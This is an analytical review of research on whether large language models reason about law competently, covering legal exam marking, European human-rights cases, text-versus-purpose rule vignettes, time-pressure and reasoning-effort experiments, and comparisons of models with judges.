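The committee found that GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case" and relied on irrelevant decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet reached a largely correct decision, but it cited articles that don't exist and contradicted itself. GPT-4.1 had trouble applying the law to the facts, but in a separate check on 101 cases it was about 98% accurate at extracting formal details such as dates, fees and deadlines.

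The committee and GPT-4o roughly agreed about language, giving GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scores of 7 and 8 out of 10. Nearly all their disagreement was about substance. GPT-4o seems to have taken fluent prose as a sign of sound legal analysis. The committee members also found the drafts convincing until they read them closely, and they warned that this "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers.

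The committee's marks are also limited evidence, because it assessed one paper per model and, unlike the Thai examiners, probably knew that machines had written the papers. All three models date from 2025, so their failure is a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

LLMs can mark legal answers in some settings, despite the gap between 37 and 88. For the Zurich questions, two authors with doctoral-level legal training refined the marking instructions. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B then marked each answer, and Fan and colleagues kept the lowest of the three marks. They compared this method with three legal experts on 50 answers, leaving out one expert at a time. In 68% to 74% of cases, the LLMs' mark was closer than the left-out expert's to the average of the other two experts' marks. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was the most generous of four models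 they compared as markers, which may explain part of the Polish gap.

Experts can also disagree about how much credit a right answer deserves without the right reason. In three of the Thai papers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion about a company director's authority but didn't cite the section that decides the point. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 LLMs mark the same answers, and 22 of them gave marks in or near the 6-to-8 range. None consistently agreed with the third examiner. A benchmark that used such markers would give substantial credit to a model that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive step.

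### Whether better reasoning brings better verdicts

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-5.4's verdicts and reasoning separately. They gave the model the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court uses a four-step test to decide whether the state interfered with expression and whether that interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared GPT-5.4's written assessments with the Court's own in 22 cases.

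GPT-5.4 agreed with the Court in 18 of the 22 cases when the prompt did not describe the test. It still went through the four steps almost every time, presumably because the test is common in legal writing. When the prompt spelled out the steps, the students' average mark for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but agreement with the Court fell to 17 cases. A program that always answered "violation" would also have agreed with the Court in 17 cases. So the verdicts alone give no reason to think that GPT-5.4 reached them by applying the test.

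Thoroughness was also almost unrelated to whether the verdict in a particular case was right, with a correlation of 0.08. But a real relationship would have been hard to detect, because most marks were near the top of the scale and GPT-5.4 got only four or five verdicts wrong under each prompt. Raina and colleagues chose recent cases because they found in early trials that models had memorised well-known ones, but about half of the recent cases could still have been in GPT-5.4's training text.

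In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a dispute about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that outsiders could hide messages in large bundles of paper and that checking every page would overburden the staff. Officially published books did not pose the same practical problem. GPT-5.4's assessments covered the steps and looked thorough but missed this difference, and the students gave them low marks for the final step. The students had the Court's judgment beside them when they marked, which made the omission easier to see.

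Even a perfect score for verdicts, like GPT-5's in an experiment on judicial decisions, does not show whether the verdicts depended on the legally relevant phrases in each case.

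## Experiments on rules whose wording and purpose conflict

Psychologists find out which facts verdicts depend on by writing versions of a case that differ only in a few chosen facts and comparing the answers. Exam scores don't show this. The four restaurant vignettes use a 2 × 2 design, varying whether someone violates the rule's text and whether they violate its purpose.

Flanagan and colleagues used this design with students in an introductory law course, who rated from 1 to 7 whether someone had broken a rule. For rules with a decent purpose, the average rating was 1.62 when the conduct violated neither text nor purpose, 4.55 when it violated only the text, 3.96 when it violated only the purpose, and 6.25 when it violated both. Violating the text therefore added 2.93 points when the conduct respected the purpose and 2.29 when it didn't, for an average effect of 2.61. The average effect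 of violating the purpose was 2.02. As a group, the students used both text and purpose, but the averages don't show whether each student weighed the two or whether some followed the text and others the purpose.

### What moves people's verdicts

Other students in the same experiment read the rules with bad purposes. In one scenario, a family forbids touching anyone outside the home. Some students read that the family feared a dangerous virus, and others that it wanted to protect its racial purity. For the bad purposes, the effect of purpose fell to 0.35, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Students who simply deferred to the rule-maker would have given weight to both purposes, because the racist family wants its rule to work as much as the frightened one does. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people depart from a rule's wording mainly because of their own moral judgment of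 the case.

Facts about the person also matter, even when they are unrelated to the rule. In the second experiment, some students read about a blind person with a well-behaved guide dog, while others read that the owner had also been cruel to the dog, carrying it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four rules, conduct that violated only the text got an average rating of 2.60 in the innocent version and 4.37 in the blameworthy one. In a third experiment, participants could say separately that the person had behaved badly, and the gap was 0.68 points. Some of the 1.77-point gap in the second experiment was therefore probably disapproval that the students had no other way to express.

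People also gave more weight to a rule's purpose when it was easy to guess from the rule. For a ban on shoes, for example, they gave more weight to keeping the floor clean than to reducing noise. Whether the person in the story knew the purpose made no difference.

### Earlier experiments and the models' uniform answers

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B. The match between the models' answers and people's varied by experiment and model, and GPT-4's was clearly the closest. Even where the correlation was high, the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because the models' answers varied less than people's.

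Less variation in answers exaggerates an effect because psychologists often calculate an effect's size by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average. A difference of 3 rating points gives an effect size of 2.6 if the standard deviation is 1.16, and 5.3 if it is 0.57.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) named this uniformity in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. For some questions, GPT-3.5's answers varied too little to analyse. One question offered a choice between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50, with either both certain or both at a 1% chance. In the original study, people's choices depended on the odds, but GPT-3.5 gave the same answer nearly every time.

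Because these experiments used published materials, the models might have seen the human results in training. The models' uniform answers might also have come from the temperature setting. Nunes and colleagues tried to address both problems in a preprint revised in August 2026 that covers five experiments and 13 models.

### New cases with the same structure

In Nunes and colleagues' first experiment, Study 1A, each participant rated 16 vignettes, four versions for each of four rules. The rules banned dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. Some of the 115 people rated the published vignettes, and the others rated new ones written for the experiment. Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o did the same. The new vignettes weren't online when the models' training data ended, in May 2024 at the latest. In the new restaurant vignettes,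 the notice reads "Dogs are forbidden" and its purpose is to stop pets from disturbing customers.

| What the conduct violates | Published vignette | New vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Joe brings an unruly pet dog | Vicky brings a noisy pet dog |
| Text only | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| Purpose only | Bill brings a naughty pet monkey | Paula brings a squawking pet parrot |
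| Neither | Steve dines with colleagues | Josh has lunch with his friend Lara |

Both the text and the purpose of a rule affected the ratings given by people and by all four models, on old and new vignettes. The models had no published ratings to repeat for the new vignettes, such as those about Louis and Paula, so this is good evidence that they were not recalling particular answers.

Nunes and colleagues designed the new vignettes to match the old ones and preregistered the prediction that people would weigh text and purpose the same way in both sets. But the effect of text on people's ratings fell from 3.08 points on the old vignettes to 2.78 on the new ones. It fell for every model too, from between 3.1 and 4.2 points to between 2.6 and 3.5. Nunes and colleagues take this as further evidence of competence, because the models responded to a difference between the sets that the researchers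 hadn't noticed.

The argument has some force, but the agreement of four models may make it look stronger than it is. The human shift is tiny, accounting for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's ratings, and a shift at least that large would appear by chance about once in 28 experiments. The models also gave more weight to purpose in the new vignettes (2.4 to 3.2 points, up from 1.7 to 2.6), and the paper reports no such change among people. Every model rated the same two sets of vignettes, so anything in the new wording that affects LLMs generally would move them all together, with a roughly even chance of moving them in the same direction as people.

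The new vignettes also contain the same cues as the old ones. In all eight restaurant cases, the word "dog" appears exactly when the conduct violates the text, and the word "pet" appears exactly when it violates the purpose, which the vignettes also describe in terms of pets. A crude program could add points for each word and produce effects of both text and purpose on both the new and old vignettes. This would be harder with the shoe rule, because someone in dirty boots violates a ban on shoes even if the description of their conduct doesn't use the word "shoes". A better test for the restaurant rule would add a quiet pet dog and a guide dog that barks at the customers.

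### Matching the spread of people's answers

Before Nunes and colleagues, researchers set the temperature to zero, left it at the default or picked a value, so they couldn't tell whether a model's answers were uniform because of the model or because of the setting. Nunes and colleagues chose, for each model, the temperature at which the variation in its answers was closest to that in people's.

They began with the standard deviation of people's ratings for each of the 16 published vignettes. They then tried ten temperatures for each model, starting from zero, and collected ten responses at each. For every temperature *T* they computed

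error(*T*) = the average over the 16 vignettes of (*s*(*T*) − *h*)²,

where *s*(*T*) is the standard deviation of the model's ratings of a vignette at that temperature and *h* is the standard deviation of people's. The temperature with the lowest error was 1.0 for Llama, 0.9 for Gemini, 0.4 for Claude and 1.8 for GPT-4o.

The models' answers still varied less than people's. In the experiment itself, the average standard deviation per vignette was 1.16 for people, about 0.70 for Llama and Gemini, 0.59 for Claude and 0.57 for GPT-4o. The difference from people was statistically significant only for Claude and GPT-4o. Some models gave certain vignettes the same rating every time.

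The same temperature applies to all 16 vignettes, so a setting high enough to reproduce people's disagreement about the guide dog may also add noise to the responses about Steve's dinner, where people agree. Raising the temperature also has little effect when one answer is far more probable than the others. If a network gives "7" a probability of 99.9% and "6" the rest, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves "7" at 97%. The chosen temperatures also may not have been the best ones, because ten responses give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

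Even if a model's answers had exactly the same spread as a crowd's, the two would not be equivalent. An average rating of 4 can mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the people answer 1 and half answer 7. The low spread is a reason not to use one model as a stand-in for a population that disagrees. It doesn't count against the model's competence, since a competent judge might well give the same verdict every time.

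### Other instructions and a reversed scale

Study 1B tested whether the results of Study 1A depended on one set of instructions. Nunes and colleagues gave the same vignettes to four newer and mostly cheaper models, Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They used four system prompts, two that only set the scene and two longer ones that also told the model how to format its answer. For some runs they also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 meant "strongly disagree". On the reversed scale, if a model had merely learned to print a high digit when a dog enters a restaurant, its answer would count as disagreeing that Joe broke the rule.

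In these vignettes, text and purpose still moved every model's ratings in the expected direction under each system prompt and scale. The prompt and scale did change the size of the effects, which ranged from about 1.8 to 2.7 for text and from 0.8 to 1.2 for purpose. Experiments on other legal questions have produced conflicting results about how much rewording matters.

Nunes and colleagues also correlated each model's average ratings with people's, separately for the old and new vignettes under every combination of prompt and scale. This gave 16 correlations per model. The lowest was 0.775, for GPT-5 Mini, and the median across all the models was about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

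A high correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds, because text and purpose give the same answer in half of the vignettes. When Flanagan and colleagues made people wait before answering, 6% said that the person broke the rule if the conduct violated neither its text nor its purpose, 26% if it violated only the purpose, 67% if it violated only the text, and 96% if it violated both. A respondent who ignored purpose and judged only by the text would give answers that correlate at 0.93 with those four figures. The correlations in Study 1B use 16 averages rather than four, so they aren't directly comparable with this one. But the separate effect of purpose is better evidence that the models took purpose into account.

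The correlations were higher for the new vignettes than for the old ones in all four models. If the models had been recalling published ratings, the old vignettes should have been easier to match. The new vignettes were online by the time of Study 1B, so some models' training data could have included them. GPT-5 Mini's probably didn't, since it ends in May 2024.

Many runs produced no usable ratings, which is a weakness of the study. The design allowed for 30,560 ratings per model, but only 18,714 remained for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly because Nunes and colleagues stopped a run when the model's answer to the attention check lacked the right digit. GPT-5 Mini lost about 16% of its ratings. If some prompts caused more of these failures than others, the remaining ratings may make the models look steadier than they were.

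### Telling a model to hurry

In their fourth experiment, Flanagan and colleagues showed 359 online participants short cases, one statement at a time. One group had 4 seconds to say whether the rule had been broken, while the other had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The two groups gave similar answers when the rule's text and purpose agreed, but the delayed group followed the text more often when they conflicted. In that group, 67% said that conduct violating only the text broke the rule, compared with 52% of the faster group, and 26% said so of conduct violating only the purpose, compared with 43%. Flanagan and colleagues think that people react morally at once and can override the reaction if they have time. However, the delayed group also saw the whole case again and had to explain each answer in writing, so the extra time may not fully explain the difference.

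In Study 2A, Nunes and colleagues gave these cases to the four models from Study 1A. After each case, they reminded the model either that it had only 4 seconds to answer or that it must reflect for 15 seconds first. They left out the written explanation because writing one might change a model's verdict.

A transformer produces its first token by passing the prompt through all its layers once, whether the prompt mentions 4 seconds or 15, so the reminders can't change how long a model computes before a one-digit answer. If the model's verdict changes, the words of the reminder must have changed it.

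The reminders had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama, but they did affect Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, mainly when the conduct violated a rule's wording but not its purpose.

| Share answering that the person broke the rule | Text only, hurried | Text only, delayed | Purpose only, hurried | Purpose only, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 67% | 43% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 70% | 46% | 49% |
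| Claude 3 Opus | 89% | 98% | 18% | 24% |

Gemini's figures for text-only cases are very close to people's, but its figures for purpose-only cases barely moved. Claude's figures moved in the same direction as people's on text-only cases and in the opposite direction on purpose-only cases. If the models had memorised the published result, they should have reproduced both halves.

The evidence for the human pattern is firmer for text than for purpose. Nunes and colleagues reanalysed the human data and report that people gave purpose significantly less weight after a delay. Flanagan and colleagues found no significant change in the weight of purpose in the analysis they had planned in advance, although responses to the purpose-only cases did shift when they analysed those cases separately. The results probably differ because Nunes and colleagues measured effects in percentage points, while Flanagan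 and colleagues used odds, on which the same percentage-point change counts as larger near 0% or 100%.

In Study 2B, Nunes and colleagues repeated the test with the newer models from Study 1B, again varying the system prompt and the digits that stood for yes and no. This time the reminders affected every model. After the instruction to reflect, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash gave more weight to text and less to purpose, as people did. Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini instead gave more weight to purpose.

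These effects were much less stable than those of text and purpose. When Nunes and colleagues analyzed each system prompt and each answer format separately, the reminders had a statistically significant effect on Qwen in only two of the six analyses, while text and purpose affected every model in all six.

The irrelevant instruction may have affected the older GPT-4o and Llama in ways that Study 2A was too small to detect. Study 2A used about 240 runs per model, each with four or eight cases, so it collected at most 1,920 answers per model. Study 2B collected about 10,000 per model, enough to detect much smaller effects. The difference in results therefore doesn't establish that the older models were better at ignoring the instruction.

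Nunes and colleagues suggest instead that models with fewer weights may rely more on memorisation, and they propose checking this by comparing different sizes within one model family. Their data can't show whether they are right, because the newer models differ from the older ones in training as well as size. It is also unclear whether Qwen 3 counts as smaller than Llama 3.2, since it has 235 billion weights to Llama's 90 billion but uses only 22 billion for any one token.

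The reminder in Study 2B may also still have affected how much computation the models did. Nunes and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting for Gemini 3 Flash, which *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) describes as very little reasoning rather than none. The short system prompts also did not tell the models how to format their replies, and the replies came in several formats. A model that wrote some text before its verdict, hidden or visible, could have written more of it when told to reflect.

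### Two favourable readings of the time-pressure results

Nunes and colleagues interpret the reminders' lack of effect on GPT-4o and Llama as a sign of mastery. They argue that people in a hurry lack resources they need to apply a rule well, whereas a model does not lose those resources and so should answer as a person with enough time would. They also interpret the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus as evidence against memorisation, because those models reproduced only half of the human pattern.

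This makes it hard to see which result would have counted against competence. Nunes and colleagues treat a model that ignores the reminder as competent, and one that responds differently from people as at least not having memorised the experiment. They do concede that Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash raise concerns about memorisation where they responded just as people do, but answer only that the effect was brittle.

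That concession may be unnecessarily large, since a model told to act as a study participant can predict a hurried person's answer without having memorised the experiment. Conversely, a model's answers might stay the same because it ignored the reminder as noise, without understanding why time is irrelevant to its own computation. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that a model has to decide whether to answer as a hurried human or as itself. Since the prompt doesn't specify which, neither choice is strong evidence about whether the model can apply a rule.

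Claude 3 Opus's purpose-only verdicts are harder to explain, because neither a good imitation of a hurried person nor indifference to time would make the model less likely to convict Bill under pressure. The simplest explanation may be that the reminder acted as an irrelevant cue, which shouldn't sway a competent reasoner. But the change was only six percentage points. A coding mistake also reversed the number of cases per run, so the models rated eight cases in the delayed condition and four in the hurried one, while people rated four and eight. Nunes and colleagues don't think this mattered.

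### More computation before the answer

Reasoning models offer a more direct test, because researchers can change how much a model computes before it answers. In Study 3, Nunes and colleagues removed the reminders and set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. At each level, they ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B (an open model from OpenAI) 60 times, with eight cases per run.

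They expected little change. Someone who has mastered the concept of a rule applies it fluently, so if a forced delay helps people only by letting them suppress a first moral reaction, more time after that shouldn't change their verdicts. Likewise, a model with the same mastery shouldn't need a long chain of thought to decide whether Derek broke the rule.

The rule's text and purpose both affected every model's verdicts at every level of effort. Nunes and colleagues found no significant effect of effort for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS gave fewer "broke the rule" verdicts at medium or high effort than at low effort, and when all five models were analysed together, these verdicts also fell slightly as effort rose. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of text fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, on a scale where 1 would mean that the text decided every case.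 In contrast, people who had more time relied more on the text.

Study 3 might have missed an effect of effort somewhat smaller than the shift of 15 percentage points among people. With 60 runs and presumably two text-only cases in each, a model gave about 120 text-only verdicts per effort level. If 60% of them were "broke the rule", and the verdicts were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two levels would be about 12 points. The margin would be narrower for a model whose answers hardly varied. Nunes and colleagues report only tests for a difference, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. To support the claim that effort makes no difference, they would need an equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand.

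The settings may also have changed the models' reasoning less than labels like "high effort" suggest. Madur found that with thinking mode on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 33 reasoning tokens per question, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Nunes and colleagues made a few extra runs to collect the models' reasoning and code its use of text and purpose, but Claude Sonnet 5 returned reasoning for only 3 of its 24 answers at high effort. If the model seldom reasoned at length even on the high setting, stable verdicts are weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

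Study 3 also had no condition without reasoning, as its lowest level was "low". Madur compared five models' answers to 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and with it off or nearly off. The majority verdict changed in 1% of the scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. This fits the claim that most verdicts don't depend on extended reasoning, although the scenarios were moral dilemmas rather than rules, and all five models already agreed on 79 of them. In the other 21, reasoning brought the models somewhat closer to agreement, so it may matter more in contested cases, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran.

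The comparison with people is also incomplete. Flanagan and colleagues compared 4 seconds with 15 and found a difference, but none of these experiments compared 15 seconds with a minute. The claim that further time would leave human verdicts unchanged is therefore a prediction, which would be inexpensive to test.

### From matching verdicts to conceptual competence

Nunes and colleagues argue that recall might explain good answers to old cases, and a bias toward certain digits might explain answers on one scale, but neither explains the combined results. They conclude that "some genuine conceptual competence seems to be at play". The experiments make simple recall of published answers, one of the four explanations of a match, unlikely to be sufficient on its own. They do much less to rule out shallow cues, and they barely address whether a competent model follows the same procedure as people.

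The choice of rules makes the conclusion harder to draw. The vehicles in the park and the guide dog are both old puzzles in legal theory, so a model's training text probably contains many discussions of them, including the lesson that a rule's wording and purpose can conflict. Law students also learn this from books, but a model could have learned how people respond to such puzzles without being able to apply an unfamiliar rule in an unfamiliar setting. The case of Louis and his service dog is too similar to that of Derek and his guide dog to show whether a model can do so. An invented rule about an invented practice would be a harder test.

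The vignettes also state the rule's purpose. Nunes and colleagues suggest that their results weaken an old objection to machine judges, that machines can't identify new features of a case that people would find relevant. But the vignettes already include those features, and a respondent only has to combine them. A judge often has to infer a statute's purpose from its wording and history, and may have to notice that a disability matters when no one has mentioned it.

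In the experiments by Flanagan and colleagues, people stopped taking a rule's purpose into account when the purpose was evil. None of the five experiments with LLMs varied the morality of the purpose, so purpose may have affected the models' judgments because they deferred to the rule-maker or because of something like moral approval. Testing models with evil purposes would help separate these explanations. A model that defers to the rule-maker should still say that someone who defeats the racist family's aim without touching anybody has broken the rule. If the model works as people do, the effect of purpose should nearly disappear. The case of the cruel dog owner could provide a similar check, because people were more willing to say that he broke the rule even though his cruelty had no bearing on its text or purpose.

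A model that passed both tests would look more human but would not necessarily be more competent. A formalist would say that the owner's cruelty is irrelevant to whether he broke a rule against dogs, and that the students who counted it made a mistake. Nunes and colleagues accept that human likeness and competence can differ in this way. Correlations with people's ratings therefore can't measure competence in cases where people let their moral reactions decide.

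## Experiments that compare models with judges

Most participants in the rule experiments were ordinary people or students, and judges may decide differently. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that we are likely to learn much about courts only from fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges. They report that in most studies lay people behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. But judges are hard to recruit, so comparisons between judges and LLMs rely on a few small experiments.

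### Judges and students on a war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges a war-crimes appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges had 55 minutes to read the file and decide whether to affirm the lower court's decision. The lawyers' briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue.

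The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. A precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically. Of these two factors, only the precedent was relevant to the legal issue. Spamann and Klöhn describe it as weak, so a judge could presumably depart from it without defying the law.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but their rates of affirming differed by 45 percent (presumably percentage points) between the two defendants. In a survey, law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but didn't mention the defendant's character, so someone who read only the reasons would have misunderstood what influenced the decisions.

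The same experiment with law students gave the opposite result. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The precedent affected the students' decisions, but the defendant's character didn't. The two groups also wrote different reasons and opened the documents in different patterns. Spamann and Klöhn treat these patterns as a rough indication of how the participants thought about the case.

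The figures for judges are very uncertain because the experiment had only 31 judges (32 according to an early abstract by Spamann and Klöhn), or about eight for each of the four versions of the case. The comparison between the two defendants compares about 16 judges with 15, which gives the 45-point gap a margin of error of roughly 30 points. The true gap could be as small as 15 points or as large as 75. The margin for the effect of the precedent is about 35 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a 25-point effect.

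A larger experiment makes the finding about precedent more credible. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal and chose a sentence. Each judge saw a precedent that disfavoured, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant, with about 100 judges in each group. The researchers again found no effect of precedent. We can therefore be fairly confident that judges gave little weight to precedent in this kind of case. The size of the sympathy effect among American judges is much less certain.

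### GPT-4o on the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the four versions of the appeal under nearly the same conditions. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant didn't. GPT-4o resembled the students, not the judges, on both factors. Posner and Saran conclude that it is "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more as the judges had. In one prompt they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited. In January 2025, they wrote that the prompts had "little success", and by October they had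 changed this to "no success".

Spamann and Klöhn had published their results with judges years earlier, so GPT-4o's training text may well have included them. But when asked what a panel of judges would do, GPT-4o wrongly predicted a decision by precedent, so it was probably not repeating the published findings.

It is less clear that following the precedent makes GPT-4o a good formalist. Someone who decides strictly by law should give a weak precedent only as much weight as the law gives it. GPT-4o may have given it too much, perhaps because legal writing usually treats precedents as important. A better test could use precedents like the three in *Judges in the Lab*. A model that understood legal authority should respond more to a strong precedent than to a weak one, and hardly at all to one from an unrelated field.

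### GPT-5 on a car accident

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case with clearer legal answers. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given it to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide. The case concerns a car accident in Kansas between two Nebraska residents, or one in Nebraska between two Kansas residents. A court in Wyoming or South Dakota must first decide which state's law governs the claim.

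Wyoming uses a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that state to be the one where both parties live. The expected answers are therefore as follows.

| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
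|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Klerman and Spamann also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, which gave eight versions. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. They found no evidence of a sympathy effect, unlike in the war-crimes appeal.

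GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time. A French account of the experiment, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, reports that the judges did so in just over half of cases. In two of the eight versions, both with the Wyoming rule, the judges also scored 100%.

GPT-5's score of 100% is some evidence that it can apply legal rules. A model that always chose Nebraska law, or always chose the law of the accident state, would get only half of the versions right. To get them all right, GPT-5 had to combine the location of the court with the location of the accident and ignore which party was more sympathetic. However, it did so in only one dispute, and repeated runs don't show how it would handle others. The two doctrines are also standard material in American law courses, and Klerman and Spamann's paper was public well before GPT-5's release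 in August 2025. The paper sets out which answers count as correct, so recall could have helped GPT-5 in a way that it couldn't have helped GPT-4o to ignore a sympathetic defendant.

The comparison with a coin toss is misleading, because a judge who always applied the law of the accident state would also score 50%, being right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota. Many of the judges seem to have favored the law of the accident state. In a summary of their paper that Lutzi (2023) posted on a law blog, Klerman and Spamann write that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to decide by the older place-of-accident rule.

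Those judges may not have been wrong, because the "most significant relationship" standard requires a judge to weigh connections, including the place of an accident. A judge who gave that place more weight than the parties' home state may have misapplied the law or may have used discretion that the standard allows. GPT-5's 100% score for South Dakota therefore means that it agreed with Klerman and Spamann's reading of the standard. That reading may well be the best one, but calling an answer "correct" is easier to justify for Wyoming.

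The experiment also can't cleanly separate the effect of having a rule from the effect of what the rule says. Klerman and Spamann acknowledge that the judges may have preferred the law of the accident state, or whichever law led to the better result. Their earlier abstract (2021) mentions that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Holste and Spamann warn that when the factors in an experiment leave most of the variation in decisions unexplained, that variation could be due to law or to something else. The judges' departures from the cap might reflect mistakes, habit, discretion or a dislike of caps.

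Sampling error also makes these rates uncertain. With 61 judges and a rate just over one half, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Each of the eight versions had only seven or eight judges, so one judge deciding differently would change that version's rate by about 13 points. Even where all eight judges followed the law, the true rate could be as low as 63%.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Klerman and Spamann (2024), the journal version of the paper, puts the rate at about 77% in Wyoming and below 50% in South Dakota. For the overall rate to be just over half, the South Dakota rate would have to be around 30%. That would make the difference between the two courts far too large to attribute to chance, yet the French account says that it was not statistically significant. The two papers may have counted unclear decisions differently. It is reasonable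 to conclude that GPT-5 gave the expected answer more often than the judges, but how much more often is uncertain.

### Law or justice, depending on the instruction

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, directly tested how decision-makers balance a legal rule against fairness, which neither of the previous experiments did. They ran six vignette experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and with legal professionals, some of them judges.

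Unlike the people, the models largely did not balance law against justice. When instructed to follow the law, they mostly ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasons. When instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict a judge's decision, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

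This suggests that the models' apparent formalism may depend on the prompt as much as on the model, since a formalist judge doesn't abandon the rules because someone mentions justice. The models seem to have applied only the consideration each instruction named, whereas people told to follow the law still gave some weight to fairness.

Posner and Saran's failed prompts are compatible with this. They asked GPT-4o to take sympathy into account while deciding a legal appeal, so the law remained the main standard. Katz and Zamir's justice instruction replaced that standard. Katz and Zamir also collected enough decisions to detect small shifts, which may be why they found that sympathy prompts had a modest effect, while Posner and Saran found none.

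Their result can be consistent with the experiments on text and purpose, in which models weighed two considerations. A rule's purpose helps to show what the rule means, so even a fairly strict lawyer may consult it, whereas fairness to a particular litigant can be a reason not to apply the rule at all. A model could therefore weigh the purpose of a ban on dogs and still apply a rule whose meaning is plain, even when doing so is unfair to a litigant.

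Katz and Zamir also found that asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models' decisions, although both affected people. GPT-4o's strong response to precedent in the war-crimes appeal does not necessarily conflict with this. The precedent in the appeal bore on the only legal issue in dispute. But if a vignette already states a clear rule and the model follows it almost every time, a precedent that supports the rule can change few of the model's decisions.

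### Less noise, but not necessarily better decisions

Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. They generally consider consistency a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks. One drawback is that a consistent model will repeat a mistake in every similar case, whereas judges who disagree give the losing side some reason to appeal.

Low variation can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Because the correct sentence is unknown, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of several judges' sentences in its place. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper suggests that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

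That inference needs more support. Suppose four judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. Their average is 5 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2 years on average. A model that always answers 6 differs from it by only 1 year, even though it ignores every difference between offenders. Being close to the average is useful if the judges' differences are mostly noise. But if the judges share a bias, a model close to their average shares it too.

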